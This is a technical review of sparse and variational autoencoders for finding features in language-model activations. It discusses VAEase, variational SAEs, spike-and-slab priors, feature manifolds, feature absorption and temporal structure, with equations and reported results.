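Lu and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, start from a weakness of the ordinary VAE. With a standard normal prior, the earlier formula for the divergence of a latent with mean μ_i and standard deviation ν_i becomes

−log ν_i + (μ_i² + ν_i²)/2 − 1/2.

This is zero only when μ_i = 0 and ν_i = 1. If an input doesn't need a latent, the penalty is therefore lowest when the encoder outputs the prior itself, which sends the decoder a random number with a typical size of 1. The encoder could instead output a value very close to zero by making ν_i tiny, but −log ν_i then becomes large.

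With a linear decoder, the average squared error is

‖x − b − Wμ‖² + Σν_i²‖w_i‖².

An unneeded latent whose decoder column has length one adds 1 to the squared reconstruction error. The Gaussian log-likelihood divides this error by 2σ², so if σ² = 0.01, the latent's noise lowers the log-likelihood by 50 nats.

Training can avoid this cost in two ways. It can shrink the column w_i to zero, which removes the latent for every input. Or it can make ν_i small, and the best value is then

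ν_i² = σ²/(σ² + ‖w_i‖²).

The activation vector x doesn't appear in this formula, so the best ν_i is the same for every input. A latent is either precise on all inputs, including those where its feature is absent, or blocked on all of them. Lu and colleagues call this *fixed sparsity*.

Fixed sparsity is a bad match for rare features. In the example with σ² = 0.01 and a column of length one, keeping the latent adds a penalty of 2.3 nats on every input where the feature is absent. Over 9,900 such inputs, the total is about 23,000 nats, compared with about 100 under the earlier spike-and-slab prior with ρ = 0.01.

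A nonlinear decoder could get around this by using a few permanently active latents to indicate which of the others to read. Lu and colleagues doubt this would work in practice, because a decoder flexible enough to do it could also overfit. With enough capacity, a VAE can reconstruct a finite training set perfectly from a single latent.

### How VAEase switches a latent off

Lu and colleagues' model, *VAEase*, changes only what the decoder receives. It multiplies each sampled latent by one minus its standard deviation:

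z̃_i = (1 − ν_i) z_i.

The decoder receives exactly zero when ν_i = 1, whatever the sample was, and almost the full z_i when ν_i is close to zero. The change adds no parameters to the VAE.

With a linear decoder whose columns have length one, the noise in a latent now adds ν_i²(1 − ν_i)² to the squared error. This term is zero at ν_i = 0 and ν_i = 1 and positive in between. At ν_i = 1/2, it adds 3.1 nats to the loss when σ² = 0.01. Training therefore favours latents that are fully on or fully off, and the same latent can be on for some inputs and off for others.

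Lu and colleagues explain why giving the decoder ν as an extra input and letting it learn what to ignore fails. The decoder could ignore the noisy samples and reconstruct the input from ν, which contains no noise. The divergence would penalise this only mildly, and it would no longer favour sparse codes.

The factor 1 − ν_i acts much like the gate h_i in z_i = h_i s_i, but it measures how precisely the encoder has specified a strength, not the probability that the feature is present. VAEase also has no inclusion probability ρ. In the earlier spike-and-slab divergence, when gates are certainly open or closed and ρ = 1/2, both states add the same penalty, so the only extra penalty for an active feature is the divergence of its magnitude. VAEase has the same extra penalty, so at these two extremes it resembles a spike-and-slab model with ρ = 1/2 and a slab variance of 1.

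Although an inclusion probability of 1/2 would normally give dense codes, VAEase gets its sparsity from the term −log ν_i, which penalizes precise strengths. For an active latent with ν_i close to σ, this term is equivalent to an L0 penalty of about σ² log(1/σ²) in the SAE loss, or 0.046 when σ² = 0.01. Training also learns σ², so there is no penalty weight to tune. Lu and colleagues present this as a main advantage over ordinary SAEs.

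In VAEase, the decoder's input depends on x through ν as well as through the sampled latents, so the loss is no longer a valid lower bound on log p(x). VAEase is therefore better understood as a sparse autoencoder that uses noise during training than as a probabilistic model of how activations arise.

### What the theorem covers

Lu and colleagues prove that VAEase can find the right number of active latents for data on a *union of manifolds*. A manifold here is a smooth, possibly curved surface, and manifold i has dimension r_i. The theorem assumes that

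- a smooth, invertible map can flatten each manifold onto an ordinary r_i-dimensional space;
- the encoder's means and the decoder's output change at a bounded rate when their inputs change;
- there are at least as many latents as the sum of all the r_i.

Then, as σ² approaches zero, the best VAEase solutions reconstruct the data with error that also approaches zero, and they use exactly r_i active latents for almost every input on manifold i. A latent counts as active if its variance ν_i² shrinks in proportion to σ². For some datasets of this kind, the best solutions of an ordinary VAE provably use the wrong number of active latents. They tend to use the sum of all the r_i on every input.

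The third assumption rules out most of what superposition is about. The theorem treats every combination of features as a separate structure, whereas a dictionary is useful because a few thousand features can recombine. Inputs that contain the same two features lie in one plane. If three features occur two at a time, there are three such planes with a total dimension of 6, so the theorem requires six latents although three features generated the data. Ten features occurring two at a time give 45 planes and require 90 latents. For 4,096 features occurring ten at a time, the number of latents required exceeds 10³⁰.

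The theorem also counts latents without saying which directions they represent. Two latents could span the correct plane while neither matches a feature.

A second theorem compares the local minima of the VAEase and SAE losses, where training can get stuck. If there are as many latents as dimensions, d, and the latents' directions are fixed and perpendicular, the VAEase loss for one input has a single minimum. An SAE loss with a common sparsity penalty can have 2^d minima for some inputs. This is an easy case because perpendicular directions rule out the overlap that leads to competing explanations of the same activation vector.

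Lu and colleagues ran a synthetic test that satisfied the theorem's third assumption, drawing 500,000 points from three four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. With 20 latents available, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 on the three subspaces. The ordinary VAE used 13 on each, close to the subspaces' combined dimension of 12, and an L1 SAE used between 8 and 11.

### VAEase on language-model activations

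Lu and colleagues ran text from the Pile, a varied collection, through a Pythia language model and collected about 2.1 million activation vectors with 512 entries each. They trained five models with 300 latents each on these vectors. Every encoder was a linear layer followed by a ReLU, and every decoder was linear. The encoders of the two variational models also had a linear layer for ν. They tuned the L1 and logarithmic penalties to make the reconstruction errors similar. A second test used models with 512 latents on 768-entry vectors that a text-embedding model produced from Yelp reviews.

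| Method | Error, Pythia | Active latents, Pythia | Error, Yelp | Active latents, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 | 0.224 | 61.9 |
| SAE with logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 | 0.230 | 56.0 |
| TopK SAE, k = 30 | 45.1 | 30.0 | 0.217 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 | 0.277 | 90.0 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 | 0.187 | 16.7 |

The ordinary VAE and VAEase differ only in the factor 1 − ν_i, which makes their comparison the most informative. On the Pythia activations, adding this factor reduced the number of active latents by about three quarters and the error by 18%. This supports the explanation that the ordinary VAE does worse because it cannot turn a latent off for individual inputs.

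The evidence that VAEase improves on SAEs is weaker. SAEs are usually trained on language models to represent more features than there are dimensions, which this dictionary can't do because it has 300 latents for 512 dimensions. The results also include only one value per method, with no spread across training runs.

The count of active latents also needs some care, because a latent counted as inactive could still contribute to the reconstruction. Lu and colleagues split the latents into two groups so that the values within each group varied as little as possible, rather than counting exact zeros. To check whether the inactive latents contributed, they masked latents one after another on photographs of clothing. The error stayed flat until they reached the active ones, and they say that other datasets gave similar results.

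It is also unclear how much the active set changes from token to token, because Lu and colleagues give no figure for language-model activations. On handwritten digits, VAEase had 16.2 active latents on average, and the active sets for different digits differed by only about 0.5 latents. On clothing photographs, it had 12.4 active latents, and the sets differed by 2.1 between classes and 0.7 within a class. Within each dataset, then, nearly the same latents were active for every image. Under a spike-and-slab prior with rare, independent features, two inputs would have few active features in common. Lu and colleagues treat the interpretability of the latents as out of scope.

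### A Gaussian prior on a TopK autoencoder

The second line of work began in August 2025 with a forum report by Baker, Li and colleagues. They proposed a *variational sparse autoencoder* (vSAE), which samples each feature activation from a Gaussian centred on the encoder's output. They hoped the noise would blur each feature into a region and push different features apart. They chose the Gaussian prior because it was simple and familiar, and thought the specific prior mattered less.

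The divergence from this prior was too weak to make the codes sparse, as one would expect from a prior that gives no special weight to zero. Baker and colleagues therefore added a TopK step. At every k they tried, the vSAE reconstructed the activations of a one-layer language model less well than an ordinary TopK SAE. It also had many more dead features (ones that never activate), and its features seemed slightly less interpretable. They attributed these results to the divergence pulling activations towards zero.

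Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper they have since revised, re-examined this result. The forum report describes the activations as samples with a variance of 1, but when the variance is fixed, the released code never samples. It passes on the mean μ. The divergence then reduces to

½ Σμ_i²,

so the supposedly variational model is a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty, the same as the ridge penalty from earlier. The forum report therefore never tested whether noise organises the features.

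An L2 penalty even works against sparsity. Suppose two features have the same direction and the input contains a component of strength c along it. The L2 penalty is proportional to c² if one feature represents the whole component, and half as large if the two features split it equally. An L1 penalty is the same in either case, and an L0 penalty doubles if both features are active.

To check the equivalence in training, Baker and Li used the same one-layer model, GELU-1L, with 512-entry activation vectors, 2,048 features and k = 256. They trained each main configuration 13 times with different random seeds. To compare two configurations, they pooled the 26 results, shuffled them repeatedly into two groups of 13, and counted how often the shuffled groups differed by as much as the real ones. This test needs at least 13 runs per configuration to reach a significance of five standard deviations.

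At first, the vSAE and the TopK SAE with an L2 penalty still gave clearly different results. The gap disappeared only after Baker and Li matched five details of the implementation:

- whether the penalty is phased in gradually;
- how the encoder handles the bias;
- the initial scale of the decoder;
- whether training removes the part of the gradient that would change the length of the dictionary columns;
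- the distribution of the initial decoder weights.

When all five details matched, the FVE differed by 0.0003, and 39% of shuffles gave a larger difference. Changing any one detail moved at least one measure by more than seven times the spread between seeds. That spread is only about 0.001 for FVE, so many of these differences are small in absolute terms, but someone comparing two SAEs from different codebases could mistake them for the effect of a new prior.

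The new runs also cast doubt on the forum report's explanation for the dead features. In the plain TopK SAE, 75% of features were active at less than a tenth of the average rate. Adding the L2 penalty spread activity more evenly in this setting, leaving almost no features below that level, although the FVE fell from 0.900 to 0.846. In a separate pair of models trained on Pythia-70M, the vSAE had only 1,474 live features out of 8,192, but it was trained without the extra loss that its TopK baseline used to revive dead features. If the forum report's models differed in the same way, that difference could explain their dead features instead of the divergence.

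Baker and colleagues had found one advantage for the vSAE, slightly more robust features on parts of the benchmark suite SAEBench. Baker and Li tested the Pythia-70M pair on two SAEBench measures of how switching off selected features affects classifiers. After they reduced the baseline to the same number of live features, the vSAE scored higher on one measure (0.10 against 0.02) and lower on the other (0.11 against 0.19). They also cite a 2026 audit in which Chanin recommends avoiding both measures, so this advantage now has little support.

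### What sampling did

Baker and Li then turned sampling on and let the encoder learn each standard deviation. The idea behind the noise is that it limits how much information a latent can carry, to about

½ log(1 + Var(μ_i)/ν_i²) nats.

For example, if the noise is as large as the variation in the mean, the limit is 0.35 nats. They expected fine distinctions between nearly identical features to disappear first, leaving more general features.

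Sampling made reconstruction much worse. The TopK SAE had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.900. With sampling, the FVE was 0.329 when the divergence had a weight of 0.0001, and it fell to zero by the time the weight reached 0.01. Removing the divergence raised the FVE only to 0.351, so sampling accounts for 96% of the gap between 0.900 and 0.329, and the divergence for the other 4%.

The figure of 0.351 applies to one initial noise level, a standard deviation of 0.37 after rescaling the activations. Baker and Li also varied the initial noise, down to the smallest value their code allows, and tested a JumpReLU version with a target L0 of 256. To measure how stable the set of active features was, they ran the same token through the model twice and computed the *Jaccard overlap*, the number of features active in both passes divided by the number active in at least one.

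| Initial noise | TopK FVE | TopK overlap | JumpReLU L0 | JumpReLU FVE | JumpReLU overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 1 | 270 | 0.921 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 270 | 0.785 | 0.709 |
| 0.08 | 0.720 | 0.262 | 269 | 0.771 | 0.722 |
| 0.14 | 0.611 | 0.169 | 268 | 0.707 | 0.719 |
| 0.22 | 0.471 | 0.109 | 331 | 0.635 | 0.553 |
| 0.37 | 0.351 | 0.086 | 203 | 0.467 | 0.320 |
| 0.61 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 122 | 0.340 | 0.263 |

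Two random sets of 256 features would share 32 features, an overlap of 0.067. The TopK overlap of 0.109 corresponds to about 50 shared features. Even with the least noise, two passes over the same token share only about 116 of the 256.

The selection is this unstable because TopK depends on small differences between activations. In a trained SAE without noise, the median gap between the 256th and 257th largest activations was 0.0001, while the smallest allowed noise was 0.05. The noise also changed the selection far from the cut-off. In one model with an initial noise of 0.22, 71% of the selected features would not have been in the top 256 without the noise, and 24% had a mean of exactly zero, so only noise had activated them.

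BatchTopK did no better. Its FVE was 0.951 without noise and between 0.246 and 0.769 with it.

Baker and Li conclude that noise destroys the TopK reconstruction by changing which features are selected. FVE and overlap rise together across the six noise levels, with a correlation of 0.95, but more noise would lower both even if neither affected the other. Noise also corrupts the strengths of correctly selected features, and each of these adds its noise variance to the squared error.

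The JumpReLU results suggest these corrupted strengths matter. At the seven noise levels where L0 stayed between 240 and 320 (some not in the table), the overlap stayed between 0.708 and 0.724, but the FVE ranged from 0.679 to 0.785. Adding the noise only after selection would separate the two effects, but Baker and Li don't report such a run.

Noise also stopped the JumpReLU model from holding its target L0. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 203 and 122. Baker and Li explain that the noise pushed activations below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At a noise level of 0.22, L0 was above the target, at 331.

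Part of the failure may come from training rather than the model. Without the divergence, nothing in the loss rewards noise, so training should reduce it to the minimum. Yet the results depend heavily on the initial noise, which suggests training didn't reach that minimum. The experiments also cover only one layer of one small model, and k = 256 is half the number of dimensions, which is much less sparse than most SAEs. With a smaller k, the features near the cut-off may be further apart and the selection more stable.

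### Noise in the strength and noise in the gate

Both the TopK and JumpReLU versions add noise to a feature's strength and then use the noisy strength to decide whether the feature is active. Uncertainty about a feature's strength therefore makes it uncertain whether the feature is active.

Suppose two features have mean strengths of 1.0 and 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, and TopK can keep only one. Both means are at least three standard deviations above zero, so both features are very probably present. But the weaker one outranks the stronger on 41% of passes, so which one TopK dropped would be close to random.

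A spike-and-slab encoder has a separate output for γ, so it could set γ near 1 for both features and still assign an uncertainty of 0.3 to each strength. Both gates would then open on nearly every pass, and the noise would affect only the strengths.

A spike-and-slab model's active sets would still vary when it is uncertain whether features are present. If 100 features each have γ = 0.9 and all the others have γ = 0, two passes share 81 features on average and activate 99 between them, an overlap of about 0.82. Some disagreement between samples is therefore correct for a probabilistic model. The TopK vSAE's disagreement is a problem because it reflects how close the features are in rank.

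With a standard normal prior, the ideal output for an absent feature is noise with a standard deviation of 1. If 2,028 of 2,048 features are absent and follow this ideal, about five or six will have sampled values above 3 or below −3 on a typical input. A present feature with a strength of 3 has to compete with them for a place in the active set. With a spike-and-slab prior, the ideal output for an absent feature is exactly zero, because its gate is closed, however large the dictionary is.

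Baker and Li show that adding Gaussian noise before the selection step of an SAE is harmful. They recommend putting the noise in the selection decision, as the Concrete relaxation does, and note that the hard-concrete gate already separates whether a feature is selected from its magnitude. They name the spike-and-slab prior as an option but don't test it. VAEase doesn't test it either, since it has neither an inclusion probability nor a probability of presence.

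A proper gate would not guarantee success. The vsPAIR model described earlier had a spike-and-slab prior and separate gates, but its gate probabilities hardly changed from one image to the next.

### The missing direct test

Searches found no direct test, meaning a study that trains a model with a spike-and-slab prior on language-model activations and compares it with a good SAE. The search terms included "spike-and-slab", "stochastic gates", "Bernoulli latents", "Bayesian dictionary learning" and "Indian buffet process". Such a study could still exist under a different name, such as "Bernoulli–Gaussian".

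The closest work found is *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025), which describes an autoencoder trained on about 6.6 million activation vectors from Llama 3.2-1B and compares it with ReLU and TopK SAEs. Its binary code records only whether each feature is present, not how strongly, so it can't show whether any slab distribution fits the strengths of present features. Tonolini et al. and Solomon et al. used spike-and-slab encoders, but mainly on images.

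## Do real feature activations fit the assumption?

Without a direct test, the best evidence comes from checking the prior's assumptions separately. In its usual form, z_i = h_i s_i, the prior makes five of them:

- an absent feature has a strength of exactly zero;
- one number along one direction describes a present feature;
- the gates of different features are independent;
- the gates at different tokens are independent;
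- a feature has the same inclusion probability ρ_i at every token.

### Exact zeros and dense features

We can't use an SAE's zeros to test the first assumption, because the SAE's activation function produces zeros whatever the data look like. Suppose a property's strength follows a standard normal distribution, so it is never exactly zero. A JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 2.33 still outputs zero on 99% of inputs. A TopK SAE with 10,000 features and k = 100 outputs at least 99% zeros even on pure noise.

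A better test is to look at the dot products before thresholding. The earlier feature has strengths around 5 and is present on 1% of inputs, with a noise variance of 1. The histogram of its dot products has a large hump at 0, a dip near 3.6 and a small second hump at 5. The second hump would be good evidence for two states. But if the slab has a mean of zero, there is no second hump, and the histogram looks like a continuous distribution with heavy tails.

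Even a clear second hump in the histogram wouldn't show that a feature is exactly zero when inactive. A point mass at zero with a noise variance of 1 gives the same histogram as a normal spike of variance 0.2 with a noise variance of 0.8, provided the slab variance also rises by 0.2. Telling the two models apart requires an independent estimate of the noise, which is hard to get under superposition because much of the apparent noise may come from other features.

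The evidence on how often features are absent is better. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied *dense* SAE features, which activate on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether these are an artefact of SAE training, they removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense features from the activation vectors at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. A new SAE trained on the remainder learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equally large set of non-dense features, the new SAE learned dense features again. At this layer, at least, the density seems to come from the model's activations.

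Most features that activate on more than 30% of tokens belong to an antipodal pair, with nearly opposite directions in both the encoder and the decoder. We would expect such pairs if the model represents a quantity that is always present and can take either sign, because an SAE with non-negative strengths needs one feature for the positive values and another for the negative values. If the quantity is symmetric around zero, each feature is zero on half of the tokens, even though the quantity itself is almost never zero. These zeros come from the sign constraint and don't mean that the quantity is absent.

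Some dense features have plausible meanings. Sun and colleagues found some that track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Every token has a position, so there is no reason to expect these features to be sparse. They also found features that separate content words from function words, and a pair that tracks the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions. But they explained fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

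The SAE's settings can also make features dense. In SAEs for GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, Gao and colleagues found many dense features starting around k = 256, and especially at k = 512. With that many features allowed to be active, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by learning the few hundred directions that explain the most variance, much like principal component analysis. These SAEs also seemed noticeably less interpretable.

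A spike-and-slab prior can fit a dense feature if its ρ_i is close to 1 and its slab covers both positive and negative values. The model could also leave some directions ungated. Sun and colleagues suggest SAEs that reserve capacity for a dense subspace, but don't build one.

### When a feature needs several numbers

The second assumption fails for features such as the day of the week. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that the days and the months each form a ring in Mistral-7B's activations. Moving an activation vector around one of these rings changes which day or month the model predicts. A position on a ring takes two coordinates, so a single strength can't specify the day.

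An SAE can still reconstruct the ring if it uses enough directions. If the ring has radius 1 and only one feature can be active at a time, keeping the error below 0.1 everywhere takes 32 evenly spaced directions. If two features can be active together, three directions are enough, because pairs of directions from the triangle in the earlier examples can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly.

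Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. For a feature that fills part of a D-dimensional sphere of radius t, with at most k < D directions active at once, the number of directions needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as

(t/ε)^((D − k)/k).

For a five-dimensional feature and k = 1, halving the error multiplies this bound by 16. Each direction then covers only a small part of the feature, which is a form of *feature splitting*.

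Splitting can also happen when there is no limit on active features, because it lowers the L1 penalty. The point at 45 degrees on the ring has coordinates (0.71, 0.71), so its penalty is 1.41λ. Adding a direction that points straight at it reduces the penalty to λ. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction within the feature's subspace lowers the average loss, even though the original directions could already reconstruct every point. The proof assumes evenly spread points, a small enough λ and the best possible code for each point, and it doesn't cover TopK.

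A spike-and-slab prior with independent gates has a similar problem. Suppose the ring feature is present on 1% of inputs. If its two coordinates have separate gates, each with ρ = 0.01, using both adds 9.19 nats (about 4.60 each). If the ring is split into 32 directions instead, each is active 1/32 as often, and using one adds 8.07 nats. If we ignore the magnitudes and the small reconstruction error, the prior favours the 32 directions over the two coordinates.

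The natural remedy is one gate for the whole group of magnitudes. We write z_g = h_g s_g, where h_g is still 0 or 1 but s_g is now a vector. Using the ring feature then adds only 4.60 nats. A shared gate also pools the evidence. With r coordinates in perpendicular directions and a zero-mean Gaussian slab, the log odds of presence become

log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) − (r/2) log(1 + τ²/σ²) + (‖y‖²/2)(1/σ² − 1/(σ² + τ²)),

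where y contains the r dot products. In the running example, with σ² = 1 and τ² = 9, a single dot product of 3 gave γ = 0.155. Two dot products of 3 under a shared gate give γ = 0.77.

### Grouped gates in practice

Dalili and Mahdavi's *subspace-aware SAE* (SASA) applies this idea without the probabilities. It divides the dictionary into groups, keeps the groups with the longest pre-activation vectors, and sets the rest to zero. A penalty also discourages unnecessary dimensions in each group.

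The researchers trained SASA on GPT-2 small with 4,096 groups of six columns and 20 active groups per token. They compared it with three kinds of ordinary SAE that had the same number of columns and about the same number of active coordinates. To test whether a group captures a whole family of concepts, such as weekdays, they picked the group that best detected the family and used its six numbers to predict which member the text mentioned. Across ten families, the accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary SAE, which could use up to six features.

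SASA did worse on two other measures. Replacing the model's activations with SASA's reconstructions preserved 98.7% of the model's predictive performance, compared with 99.6–99.7% for the others. When a language model wrote an explanation of each group or feature and used the explanation to predict where that group or feature would activate, the scores were 83.2% for SASA and 86.3–88.4% for the ordinary SAEs. A group that contains the seven days of the week may be harder to describe in a sentence than a single feature. The training setups also differed slightly, since only SASA used normalised inputs and a learning rate that increased gradually at the start.

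Interventions on Mistral-7B suggest that the model uses these subspaces. Adding a vector from the month group raised the total probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7%. On prompts where a month was likely, removing the activation's component in that group's subspace lowered this probability from 86.1% to 40.9%. Random vectors had almost no effect.

It is less clear how common such features are. Fel, Kowal and Byun applied the same principle to image models in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*. Each group had 16 dimensions, but across 32,000 concepts in the model DINOv3, the groups effectively used two to four on average. This suggests that most visual concepts are multidimensional, although a method that looks for groups could also merge one-dimensional features that often occur together. The result may not apply to text, because images are projections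 of a three-dimensional world.

For language models, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a way to recover multidimensional features from an ordinary SAE. The method clusters the trained SAE's features by which ones activate together, then examines the space each cluster spans. In Llama 3.1 8B, some clusters revealed curved shapes. Individual features covered overlapping parts of these shapes, such as the cold and hot ends of a temperature scale.

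Splitting could also use up capacity that an SAE needs for other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) study this with a simple model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. An SAE has N directions, and each can either represent a new, rarer feature or cover a common manifold (here, a curved shape such as the ring of weekdays) more finely. Suppose the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a feature covered by n directions falls as n^(−β).

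If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, doubling the dictionary would add about 66% more features. In one of the paper's simulations, one very common manifold took up most of the dictionary, and an SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs are in this situation, because nobody has measured α or β for the true features. Their experiments give mixed evidence. SAEs trained on a circle spread dozens of directions around it. But when the distance from the centre also varied, so that a present feature could be stronger or weaker, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra directions much earlier. Real features probably vary in strength, which makes the worst case less likely.

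### The shapes that encoders can detect

A better prior helps little if the encoder can't compute the gates it requires. In the running example, a shared gate for two coordinates should open when the vector of dot products is longer than 3.92, whatever its direction. This region is the outside of a circle, which no single linear threshold can describe.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out the equivalent limits for standard SAEs in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* A ReLU or JumpReLU feature activates on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. A TopK feature activates when its pre-activation is among the k largest. The inputs that activate it form a wedge-shaped region, so it can isolate a concept only if that concept has its own range of angles. A fixed k also prevents TopK from using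 more features for concepts with more dimensions.

ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs failed to isolate a concept in two-dimensional artificial data when no straight line separated its cluster from the others. TopK SAEs poorly reconstructed concepts with more than k dimensions in artificial data whose concepts differed in dimension. Hindupur and colleagues found similar problems in a small transformer trained on formal languages and in the image model DINOv2.

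Their alternative, *SpaDE*, computes the squared distance between the input and a learned prototype for each feature. It then turns the distances into non-negative strengths that add up to 1, most of them zero. This allows curved or enclosed regions and a variable number of active features. However, because the sum is fixed, one feature can be stronger only if others are weaker, so the slabs can't be independent. SpaDE also covers a manifold with many local features. Hindupur and colleagues count this as a success, but Dalili and Mahdavi would call it splitting. Local features are useful for detecting Tuesday, but a shared subspace is better for representing how Tuesday relates to Wednesday. The SpaDE experiments don't include a model trained on natural language.

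### When one feature implies another

The third assumption, independence between features, fails wherever concepts form a hierarchy. For example, "animal" is present whenever "dog" is. Suppose "animal" is present on 10% of tokens and "dog" on 2%, in perpendicular directions and each with strength 1 when present. An SAE with the correct dictionary then has an average of 0.12 active features per token.

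It can lower the loss by changing the "dog" column to mean "dog and animal" and keeping the "animal" feature off whenever a dog is present. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the average L0 falls to 0.10 and the L1 penalty falls from 0.12λ to 0.108λ. The "animal" feature now misses every dog, which is a fifth of its true occurrences. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this *feature absorption*.

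They first produced it with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, an SAE with an L1 penalty recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the SAE learned one column for the combination of the two and stopped activating its latent for feature 0 whenever feature 1 was present. The other two features were unaffected.

The same pattern appears in language models. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one feature activates on most tokens that start with the letter S but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" activates instead, and its direction contains a small component of "starts with S". Switching off the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, switching the feature off had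 no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU designs. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates how often it happens, because it counts only cases where the main features are completely off and one other feature clearly takes over.

A spike-and-slab prior with independent gates also rewards absorption, even when every ρ_i is correct. The table shows the average −log p(h), in nats per token, for the gates in the "dog" example. The coupled prior assigns each combination of gates a probability equal to how often it occurs.

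| Dictionary | Independent gates | Coupled gates |
|---|---|---|
| Separate "dog" and "animal" | 0.423 | 0.375 |
| "Dog" absorbs "animal" | 0.377 | 0.375 |

Coupling removes the reward for absorption but doesn't favour the correct dictionary, because both dictionaries describe the same three situations (no animal, a dog, or another animal). Only the magnitudes can distinguish the two dictionaries. If the strengths of "dog" and "animal" vary separately, a single column can't reproduce every combination, so absorption leaves an error.

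Garrigues and Olshausen (2008) proposed a prior with coupled gates for natural images. In terms of 0-or-1 gates, it has the form

p(h) ∝ exp(Σ b_i h_i + Σ_{i<j} J_ij h_i h_j).

A positive J_ij makes two features more likely to occur together, and a negative one makes them less likely to. For example, with b = −2.4 for "animal", b = −9.1 for "dog" and J = 7.7, the probability that "dog" is active without "animal" is about one in 10,000. The model learned both positive and negative couplings between neighbouring image features when trained on natural images.

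This prior is hard to scale. A dictionary of 4,096 features has 8.4 million pairs, each with its own coupling, which is four times as many numbers as the dictionary itself has in 512 dimensions. The couplings are also hard to learn because the probabilities have to sum to 1 over all 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ combinations of gates. No one seems to have published a test of this prior on language-model activations.

A Gaussian prior with correlated strengths is much easier to compute. In a 2025 toy experiment, a variational autoencoder with such a prior was trained on artificial data with 32 features. With three features correlated at 0.8, its mean squared error was 0.018, compared with 0.025 for an SAE with an L1 penalty. But it also used more features per input (14 instead of 10), which could lower the error by itself. The published figures don't compare the correlated prior with an uncorrelated one, so it's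 unclear whether the correlations helped. A Gaussian prior also has no gates, so it can't represent the rule that the dog feature is active only when the animal feature is.

More direct remedies build the hierarchy into the SAE. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, learns hierarchical feature structures. Grouped gates also help, perhaps because a parent and its children can share a group. On the first-letter test with GPT-2 small, Dalili and Mahdavi found complete absorption in 8.7% of cases for SASA and 21.4% for the best ordinary SAE. On their ten concept families, such as animals, a broader measure of absorption fell from 46.4% to 23.9%. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which counts a group of six columns as one unit but scores an ordinary SAE's features individually.

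The opposite error is also possible, with one parent feature replacing its children. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also call this absorption and calculate when an L0 penalty favours it. Suppose k children of the same parent are active, and each adds its own component of length α to the direction they share. Representing all the children adds kλ to the loss. Representing only the parent adds λ plus a squared error of kα². The parent alone is cheaper when

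λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With three active children and α = 0.5, this happens above λ = 0.375. In artificial data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. A smaller assumed ρ implies a larger λ, so underestimating how common features are could erase distinctions within a family.

### Tokens in a sequence

The fourth assumption doesn't account for topics in text. If one token is in a French passage, the next one probably is too. Suppose "French" is present on 1% of tokens overall but continues to the next token with probability 99%, so a French passage lasts 100 tokens on average. If we know the previous token was French, the prior log odds for the next one are +4.60 instead of −4.60. In the running example, a dot product of 2 then gives γ = 0.995, compared with 0.019 under independence.

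Standard SAEs assume this independence because their loss adds a separate penalty for each token. Lubana and colleagues write the implied prior as

p(z₁, …, z_T) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_T),

with the same distribution p at every position. The number of active features at each token is then also an independent draw from one fixed distribution.

They compared this prior with the activations of two language models on varied text. The correlation between activation vectors a given distance apart changed with position in the text, which a fixed distribution doesn't allow. They also projected each activation vector onto the main directions of the preceding tokens' vectors. With up to 100 preceding tokens, this captured about 80% of the variance, but that figure overstates how predictable the next vector is, because the projection uses the vector itself to choose the weights. A module they trained to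 predict activations from context explained only 29–40% of the variance.

An SAE can still find persistent features with an incorrect prior. If the dot product is 5, γ is above 0.99 with or without the context, so the independence assumption hardly matters. It matters most for faint features and when several sets of features explain the same vector about equally well.

Lubana and colleagues propose *Temporal Feature Analysis*, which splits each activation vector into two parts,

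x_t = Wp_t + Wn_t.

An attention layer computes p_t, the predictable part, from the earlier tokens, using the current token to decide which of them are relevant. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder then computes a sparse code n_t, the novel part, from what remains. The sparsity constraint applies only to n_t, so features can persist through p_t without counting toward the limit on active features.

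They trained it on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the fraction of variance explained.

| Text | BatchTopK SAE | Temporal Feature Analysis | Prediction module alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Web pages | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
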